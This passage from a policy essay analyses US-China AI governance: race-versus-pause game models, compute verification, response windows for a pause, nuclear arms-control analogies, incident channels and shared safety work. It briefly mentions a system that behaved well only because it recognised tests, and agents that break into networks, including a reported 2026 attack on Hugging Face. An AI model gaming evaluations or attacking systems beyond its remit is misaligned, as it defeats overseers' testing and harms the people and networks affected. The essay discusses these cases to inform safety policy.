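Critics of a moratorium often assume that each state does best by racing whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues examine this assumption with a four-variable model. The capability gap, Δ, is how far ahead the leader is. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where coming second is no disadvantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. *C* is the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do to both states, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone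 is about what building superintelligence would take. The higher it is, the more the result depends on luck. A state that pauses takes every precaution, whereas a state that races moves faster but has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest, so losing safely is worth 0, and there is almost no uncertainty, so a state that races is sure to beat one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. The joint pause is therefore stable when 0.5 is greater than 0.85 − 0.15*C*, or when *C* is above about 2.3. This means the drop from defeat to catastrophe must be more than about 2.3 times the drop from victory to defeat.

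But joint racing is also stable, as in the stag hunt. If both states race, each gets 0.425 − 0.15*C*. A state that pauses while its rival races gets −0.15*C*, because it is certain to lose and still faces the rival's 15 per cent risk. When its rival races, a state therefore does better by 0.425 if it races too, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Some uncertainty makes restraint easier. If σ is 0.1, a state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of beating an equal rival that races, so it has something to gain from being careful even then. The formulas that Roussel and colleagues give lead to four possible outcomes, shown here for an even match and for a leader that would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice:

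| Outcome | What the states do | Even match | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

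A clear lead can therefore make a pause more or less likely. If *C* is 5, equal states need to trust each other before they pause, while unequal ones pause even without trust. If *C* is 2, equal states can agree to pause, but a laggard will race against a leader that has paused, because racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, presents a simpler model. The first country to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If one country accelerates and the other is careful, the careful one still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). When this gain is larger than *c*, the game is a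 prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When it is smaller, they may still race, but they can also both settle on being careful. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 1.8, so the countries race if *c* is 1 but can both be careful if *c* is 3.

The two models are more alike than their titles suggest. In the even match above, racing alone amounts to taking the whole prize with an expected loss of 0.15(1 + *C*). Substituting that loss for *c* in the RAND condition gives the same threshold of about 2.3. The main difference is in how bad and how likely governments think a catastrophe would be.

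Small differences in the estimated risk greatly change the threshold for a stable pause. The threshold is 2.3 at a 15 per cent risk, 9 at 5 per cent and 49 at 1 per cent. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 per cent after reviewing surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. A president who calls the danger a hoax presumably puts the risk far lower.

Roussel and colleagues' evidence that governments are becoming more worried is also dated. It consists mostly of open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. It includes Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump had revoked 16 months before the paper appeared. Polls show that many Americans fear AI, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that public concern doesn't automatically change policy, and that a president facing an election every four years may not do what is best for the country over decades.

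A pause in the model also differs from a moratorium, because someone still builds superintelligence eventually. If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, and the loser still loses everything. A government might accept a slower race on those terms but refuse a ban with no end date, or the reverse.

Abraham and colleagues consider a race with many rounds, any of which may bring AGI. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of renewed racing can keep both sides careful, provided that they do better before AGI arrives if both develop carefully than if both accelerate. This threat weakens as AGI seems nearer, because the two sides expect fewer rounds in which to benefit from mutual care.

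### What inspectors could count and what a state could hide

Most proposals for verification begin with computing power, because outsiders can estimate the number of chips in a data centre more easily than they can judge what its models can do.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous AI advances while keeping today's safe applications available. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and inspectors would track chips and check how they were used. As a rough guide, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about a month to do 10²⁴ operations, and 100 need about ten months. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds can therefore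 estimate the largest run it could finish in a given time.

The best-known alternative is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published in July 2026. In this scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, let AI advance slowly until it matches top human experts in 2035, pause, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and large training runs take place only in data centres that inspectors have audited. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and says that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal.

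Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it is feasible to check whether states are complying with an agreement to stop or slow AI development. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that states could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), a summary of an interview with him. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

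If the two countries had 20 million advanced chips between them, the remaining 1 per cent would be 200,000, enough to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in well under a day. Hidden chips would probably be scattered over many small sites, though, which would make large training runs harder because they need fast connections between chips. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is a good argument for the years before 2035, when the open projects are still advancing, but a much weaker one during the pause, when they have stopped and a secret project only has to catch up.

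Improvements in algorithms are harder to monitor than chips. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, after five years a fixed limit on computing power permits a model that would once have needed 32 times the limit. The institute's draft would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to check, whereas Plan A would let research continue but make it transparent. A ban is difficult to police because a new idea may exist only in somebody's head. Transparency makes secret breakthroughs less likely, but it also lets anybody with hidden chips use the published ideas. Scher and colleagues concede that new methods could make their treaty less effective.

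The history of biological weapons shows how much a state can hide when research needs no unusual equipment. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, which provided for no routine inspections. It then built a huge secret programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments suspected this, but Moscow did not admit it until 1992. A large AI project would probably be harder to hide because it would need a lot of power and chips.

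### Why inspection can alarm the side that allows it

Stricter inspection would catch more cheating, but it would also reveal more about the country under inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main reason states rarely agree to limit their weapons. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. For many weapons, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

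Iraq had good reason to fear inspectors in the 1990s. While the United Nations checked whether Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, American intelligence used the inspections to listen in on Saddam Hussein's security forces. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and some of the targets belonged to those same forces. Iraq had hidden weapons work earlier, but after the spying and the bombing, even a government with nothing left to hide might have kept inspectors out.

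If Chinese inspectors visited the Texas data centre described earlier, they would learn where its power and cooling equipment was, which a saboteur would want to know. They might also see how an American company trains its models. Because the building has many uses, they could also come across secrets unrelated to the treaty. American inspectors in China would pose the same problem for Beijing.

Negotiators have sometimes found a way round this. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, which contained a very similar stage. American inspectors lived for years outside the gates of the factory at Votkinsk. They were not free to look round the factory, but they could check vehicles large enough to carry the banned missile, in some cases by X-ray. Soviet inspectors could do the same at a plant in Utah.

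An AI treaty might use a sealed device that reported the size of a training run without revealing the model or the data. The host would need to be sure that the device wasn't being used to spy, and the inspectors that the host hadn't tampered with it. It would help if engineers worked on this problem before any treaty existed, because negotiators are unlikely to have years to wait for a solution.

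### How long a pause could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke a pause, a period he calls the response window. In his main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader and initially makes about four-fifths of its progress by learning from it. The follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If both countries pause and the follower cheats from the first day, the leader has up to 12 months to find out and resume development.

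But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year at a given level of AI. On these assumptions, a secret project that begins 12 months into the pause needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that begins after 24 months needs 5.7. After 24 months, the leader appears to be as far ahead as it was at the start of the pause, but it has less than half as long to respond.

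To find out when the window becomes too short, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and its rival, which is still pausing, gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the rival restarts and both get 1.0, as in a race. If the chance of this is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, which equals the 2.5 from keeping the agreement when *q* is about 32 per cent. With these payoffs, inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would catch only one case in three in time.

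The shorter the window, the more inspection it takes to deter cheating. If inspectors find proof of cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). That chance reaches the 32 per cent needed for deterrence when *m* × *w* is 0.383. In the example, inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and the agreement is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a race. Neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month, at which proof would take 18 months on average. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter than that, deterring cheating takes so much inspection that each country would prefer a race. In the main example, the window becomes that short 18.9 months into the pause.

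Different assumptions move the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8, after which the planned end of the pause comes before cheating could succeed |
| Inspection costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
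| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and does all its own research | It can't start |

In the last row, a follower as well equipped as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement to begin at the original cost of inspection. This counts against the expectation that equal powers find it easier to agree. If inspection cost half as much, an agreement between such rivals could at least begin.

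Plan A would need to last well beyond every date in the table, because its pause runs for five years. It would start from a less favourable position than Gan's main example. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would force AI companies to be more transparent and would spread power across more companies and countries. As a result, the follower might be much closer to the leader by 2035, which would shorten the response window.

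The plan has some answers to this. Gan assumes that the follower's research capacity keeps growing, but inspectors who track chips would make it harder for a secret project to get more of them. His follower is otherwise a plausible model of such a project, since in the main example its own research needs computing power equal to only 1.7 per cent of the leader's. If a treaty also stopped both countries from adding chips, the window would hardly shrink, but there would be fewer chips for medicine, business and other uses of AI.

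Plan A also includes a different punishment for cheating. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, each side could destroy the computing power its rival had added since the deal. The new chips might have kill switches, or each side might build its new data centres in a third country within the other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If computing power doubled every six months, three-quarters of all chips could be destroyed this way after a year, so a country that cheated could lose much of what it hoped to gain.

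The usual threat for enforcing an agreement, to start racing again, may not be believable. Gan uses Plan A's estimates to build a scenario in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather let its rival get ahead than resume the race. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and after 10.4 months the window is too short. Kill switches would avoid that problem, but in a crisis over Taiwan either government might use them first, or fear that the other was about to.

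The exact dates deserve little weight. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection himself, and he says that no evidence guides some of them. He also assumes that a country suffers a serious loss as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier, though in his example a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still finish first. His general point is more convincing. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, secret projects that start later will be faster, so inspections that are adequate at the start may be too slow two years later.

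An agreement that would deter a rational government could still fail if a country cheated anyway. In Gan's model, at the lowest rate of inspection that deters cheating, a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much inspection, which is more than three times what either country would pay for. Gan counts only the financial cost of inspection, not the loss of secrets that worries Coe and Vaynman.

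Plan A is more optimistic. It puts a secret project's chance of winning below 10 per cent in its scenario and concludes that such a project wouldn't be worth trying. That conclusion would be right under Gan's payoffs, which make cheating worthwhile only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. A reader quoted this estimate in a comment on an AI Futures Project article and objected that slowing America might be a goal in itself, so China could sign, cheat and come out ahead even if the secret project failed. The objection holds if China would suffer little when the Americans found out, but it is much weaker if China would lose most of its new data centres.

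The benefits of a pause also depend on what happens afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a two-year pause in which both countries do safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent. But this assumes that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If the other country completes its own system with weaker safety work, the risk after the same pause is 79 per cent. An agreement that paused development but did nothing to make both countries careful later might achieve very little.

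### What the nuclear comparison supports

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The most encouraging lesson is that enemies can limit dangerous technology and let each other check compliance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did while thousands of their warheads were aimed at each other. Mauricio Baker, in one of the reviewed works, argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the inspection methods in advance.

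Nuclear history also shows which offers a rival is likely to refuse. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control but let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than 20 years later, when both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Beijing might see an AI pause that fixed the American lead in place much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. Terms that let China catch up might be easier for Beijing to accept, but they would shorten the response window and alarm Washington.

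The comparison with nuclear arms control is weakest for detection. Uranium is radioactive and enriching it takes specialised plants, whereas a hidden chip gives off only heat. A thief would have to physically move a warhead but can copy a finished AI model in hours, and a company can't take back a model it has released. Governments controlled nuclear research from early on, while private companies do most AI research. There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to persuade everyone that the danger is real.

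Nuclear treaties could also work when disputes took years to resolve. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a missile defence treaty prohibited it. The Soviet Union insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The dispute did limited damage because one radar could not change the balance of power. If a pause in AI development left only seven months to respond to a violation, inspectors and politicians would have to find the evidence, agree on what it meant and act on it in about a tenth of the time the Krasnoyarsk dispute took.

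Even good nuclear agreements have not lasted. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that by the time Russia suspended New START's transparency measures in 2023, the parties had already abandoned the INF Treaty and two others, on military openness and on conventional forces in Europe. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. These treaties still made the world safer while they worked. But if a missile treaty collapses, each side needs years to build many more missiles, whereas the end of an AI pause could make several years of accumulated computing power available at once.

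### Where the two governments stand

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Technical work on inspections can't create it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that, with nuclear weapons, two sides must be open in principle to a deal before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one.

The US government is not open to an agreement to stop or slow AI development, as Trump made clear in Shenzhen in November 2026 when he again rejected global regulation of AI. He seems to see a large advantage in winning and a small risk of catastrophe. In Roussel's model, that combination leads to a race even if China would prefer a pause.

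Beijing's position is less clear. It rejected Dario Amodei's slowdown, but that came with chip controls, so the rejection doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a pause on equal terms. At the same Shenzhen meeting, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific agreed safety mechanism. Xi has also called for shared rules and technical standards, which could make AI safer without slowing anyone down. He may want only that, or he may see little point in offering a pause to a president who has already rejected the idea.

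## Incident channels, shared safety work and shared benefits

Two governments that refuse to slow down can still make their race less dangerous. Warning each other about accidents makes it less likely that either will mistake one for an attack. If they share safety methods, neither is as likely to cause a disaster that the other knew how to prevent. And if each promises to share part of the gains should it win, both have less reason to take risks to win. These measures don't require verified limits, and each side remains free to try to win.

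### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

According to Pacific Forum (2024), a research institute in Hawaii, the US and Chinese governments had almost no working contacts below their most senior officials in the spring of 2023, but had more than 20 regular dialogues by late 2024. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this understanding, which would still allow an AI system to judge whether missiles were coming and advise a president what to do about them.

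Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump's administration proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two presidents then agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. The White House's description of both closely matches the one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

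On 10 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told an audience in New York that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against overestimating how much the two countries' interests overlap.

Xi made a general call for coordination on AI safety when the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The American claims after the meeting went further. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Bessent said on television that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US,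 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a battle already under way would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Either rule might mean little in practice, because an officer with 20 seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision but will probably accept whatever the computer recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machines in this way unless governments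 clearly define which decisions belong to people.

| Agreement | Who has confirmed it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Both governments | Whether AI may advise or give warning |
| Dialogue on AI, September 2026 | Both governments | Its agenda and who takes part |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Both governments | Which incidents count, who answers and what they share |
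| Exchange of testing practices, November 2026 | Bessent, as something he expected | Which tests, and whether to share results |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent | Which decisions, and what a human must do |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump | Everything |

The American and Chinese armed forces also discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In September they had promised to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue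 on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel would need

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Shanghai hospital's network and shuts it down. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American computers. They don't know whether it is an accident or the start of a larger attack, and China's military may want to respond before they find out. Through an incident channel, American officials could say that it was an accident, list the computers involved and say when the company would disconnect them. An attacker might tell the same story, but the investigators could check whether the intrusion stopped at the stated time.

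The two governments have not announced whether a case like this would qualify. Experts who spoke to VOA gave different criteria. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would probably qualify. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which would include the hospital but not a break-in that did no damage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

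The channel also needs people to answer it. Triolo suggests a technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' AI safety institutes, and he thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. A simple calculation shows why company reporting matters. Suppose Beijing thinks that 30 per cent of such break-ins are deliberate, and that a government behind a deliberate one would falsely report it as an accident half the time. If Washington reports every real accident at once, a call lowers Beijing's estimate of the chance that the break-in was deliberate to about 18 per cent. If Washington learns of only half its accidents in time to call, the channel is useless, because the estimate stays at 30 per cent whether or not Washington calls.

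Companies can take a week to learn what their own agents have done, which would be far too long if the agents had attacked a Chinese power station. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

A useful warning may also reveal secrets. To help the hospital, the Americans might have to describe the flaw that the agent exploited, and Chinese intelligence could then use the same flaw elsewhere. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect such information. They could first send only what the victim needs to stop the damage, and send the technical explanation after everyone has repaired the flaw.

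Channels between the American and Chinese governments have often failed when they were needed. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. ICAS's *Trump's Return Scrambles Outlook* says the balloon also interrupted an early attempt to repair relations. Beijing tends to treat military contact as a favour that it can withdraw when it is angry. It would be less likely to cut off an AI channel that engineers ran and used routinely for minor incidents, because it would then lose useful warnings.

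The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline successfully in June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship during the Six-Day War, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to help. More recently, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) credited the contacts that Biden restored with improving crisis management between the United States and China. But neither case shows that a channel would work if one government feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. A truthful message about an accident would not remove that fear.

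Another objection is that talks can be a cover for racing. A president can point to a dialogue whenever voters ask for real limits, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme behind a treaty. In November the Trump administration tightened its chip controls and announced joint guardrails within the same week. However, two rivals can want to avoid an accidental war without wanting to stop competing, so continued racing doesn't prove that the channel is a sham. There would be stronger evidence of that if, a year from now, neither government had named an office to run the channel or reported an incident that embarrassed one of its own companies.

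### Safety methods that rivals can share

A warning after an accident comes too late for a developer that did not know how to prevent it. The best things to share beforehand are those that help a rival notice or contain a danger but give little help in making a more capable model. In the earlier story of the secret American project, for example, a researcher found that her system behaved well only because it recognised tests. She could tell a Chinese laboratory how to disguise its tests without telling it how to build the system.

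| What a country might share | What the rival gains | What the rival might misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to detect a model that hides its abilities | A chance to find a flaw that ordinary tests miss | Probably little |
| Procedures for isolating and shutting down an agent | A faster response to an accident | Details of the sharer's own security |
| Reports of accidents | Knowledge of which safeguards failed | Security flaws that nobody has repaired |
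| Detailed tests of help with biological weapons | A way to identify dangerous models | The answers, which could guide a weapon maker |
| Training methods that make models follow instructions | Models that are easier to control | The same methods, to build more useful models |

The last row is the hardest, because a country that shared its methods for training on human feedback would also help its rival build better products. In a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared kinds of research by how much they might advance dangerous abilities, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. They concluded that shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI were among the more suitable areas for cooperation.

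Nuclear rivals also had to decide whether to share safety technology. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks that prevented unauthorised use. American officials described the general idea in public, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would copy it. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, Bill Clinton's administration refused, because the details might have revealed too much about how American weapons worked. The two decisions are consistent, because a country can often share the idea behind a safeguard even when it must keep the engineering secret.

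Scientists can explore what is safe to share before their governments are ready to. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together researchers including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 the participants proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

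Such statements aren't binding, and the people who sign them rarely run companies or ministries. But unofficial talks have changed policy before. From the late 1950s, American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, where the Americans argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet leaders at first found this absurd. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits these contacts with helping to change their minds before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The change took most of a decade, which is a long time in AI development.

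Shared safety work can also backfire if it makes states more willing to deploy a dangerous technology, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. This is a reason to share methods for detecting danger before methods for reducing it. A government that discovers its system is unsafe has a new reason to wait, whereas one that has made its system slightly safer may think it no longer needs to.

### Sharing the winner's gains

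In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a promise to share the prize would lower enmity. Take the earlier pair of teams, whose capabilities differ by 0.2, and suppose they consider losing as bad as a disaster. If the winner must give the loser a share *b* of a prize worth 1, winning safely is worth 1 − *b* and losing safely is worth *b*. Enmity then falls from 1 to 1 − *b*/(1 − *b*), and the leader can afford to be more careful:

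| Loser's share | Enmity | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 44% | 0.20 | Almost none | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The leader does best by giving away nearly half the prize, because if it didn't promise to share, it would probably cause a disaster and get nothing. In practice, it could share benefits and give up less than that. For example, if AI finds a cure for a disease, Chinese patients can use it without depriving American ones. But Beijing may fear domination more than poverty, and free medicine would do little to ease that fear.

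The commitment problem is harder to solve, because nobody can force a state with superintelligence to keep its promises. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposes a bargain that begins before any state wins the race. The leader regularly shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard stays out of the most dangerous research. The paper models this bargain on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

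Money would not work as well as shared knowledge. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop once the laggard had fallen too far behind to resume racing. If it paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, since it receives technology the leader has already tested.

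When much depends on being first, the bargain works only for a narrow range of gaps between the leader and the laggard. A laggard that is far behind can't threaten the leader enough to make it share. One that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up. Nobody knows whether China falls within this range.

Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can work even if the two sides can't observe each other perfectly. They argue that a leader often has to give up the profit from selling a discovery to keep it hidden. This discourages hiding less than it did in 2022, because AI companies now use their best models in their own research for months before releasing them.

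The nuclear record is encouraging but mixed. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was an important reason why countries such as Egypt and Ukraine went without them, though they acknowledge that alliances also mattered. But civilian help also contributed to India's first nuclear test, in 1974, which used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Ukraine gave up the warheads it inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia later invaded it. A government deciding whether to give up superintelligence would probably give more weight to Ukraine's experience than to Egypt's.

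Shared knowledge could also help the laggard catch up. In the example above, if the leader promises 40 per cent of the prize but its shared discoveries also halve the gap, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent instead of 40, which removes most of the benefit of sharing. The leader should therefore prefer to share products, such as medicines or the use of a supervised model, and withhold methods for building better models. But with products alone, the laggard might not be able to resume the race, and the bargain relies on that threat. I doubt any formula would fully satisfy both requirements.

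Neither government is offering such a bargain. Trump does not want to share America's technological lead with China, according to VOA. China shares its AI more readily with other countries, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 of them, mostly in the global South (Asia Times, 2026). Those partnerships may spread benefits, but they also win China customers and allies, so they could just as easily intensify the competition.

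### What one state can do alone

Some useful steps don't require an agreement with China. The United States could require its developers to report serious incidents to a federal office within hours, which would help Americans even if China did not cooperate. California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but it normally gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Trump's campaign against state AI laws could remove this source of information unless a federal rule replaced it.

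A state can also test its models before release, secure them against theft and publish safety research that carries little risk. These steps help protect its people whatever its rival does, but they do little about dangerous systems that the rival builds.

States can also make promises on their own. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, two years before Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle. In June 1963, John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. Kennedy's announcement was not the only reason, since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers and they had been negotiating for years.

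Countries could see whether a rival had stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because anyone with the right instruments could detect an explosion. An AI company can stop a training run without outsiders noticing, so a government that wanted to show similar restraint would have to choose a step its rival could see. The United States, for example, might publish its companies' accident reports or invite Chinese scientists to watch a safety test on a publicly downloadable model.
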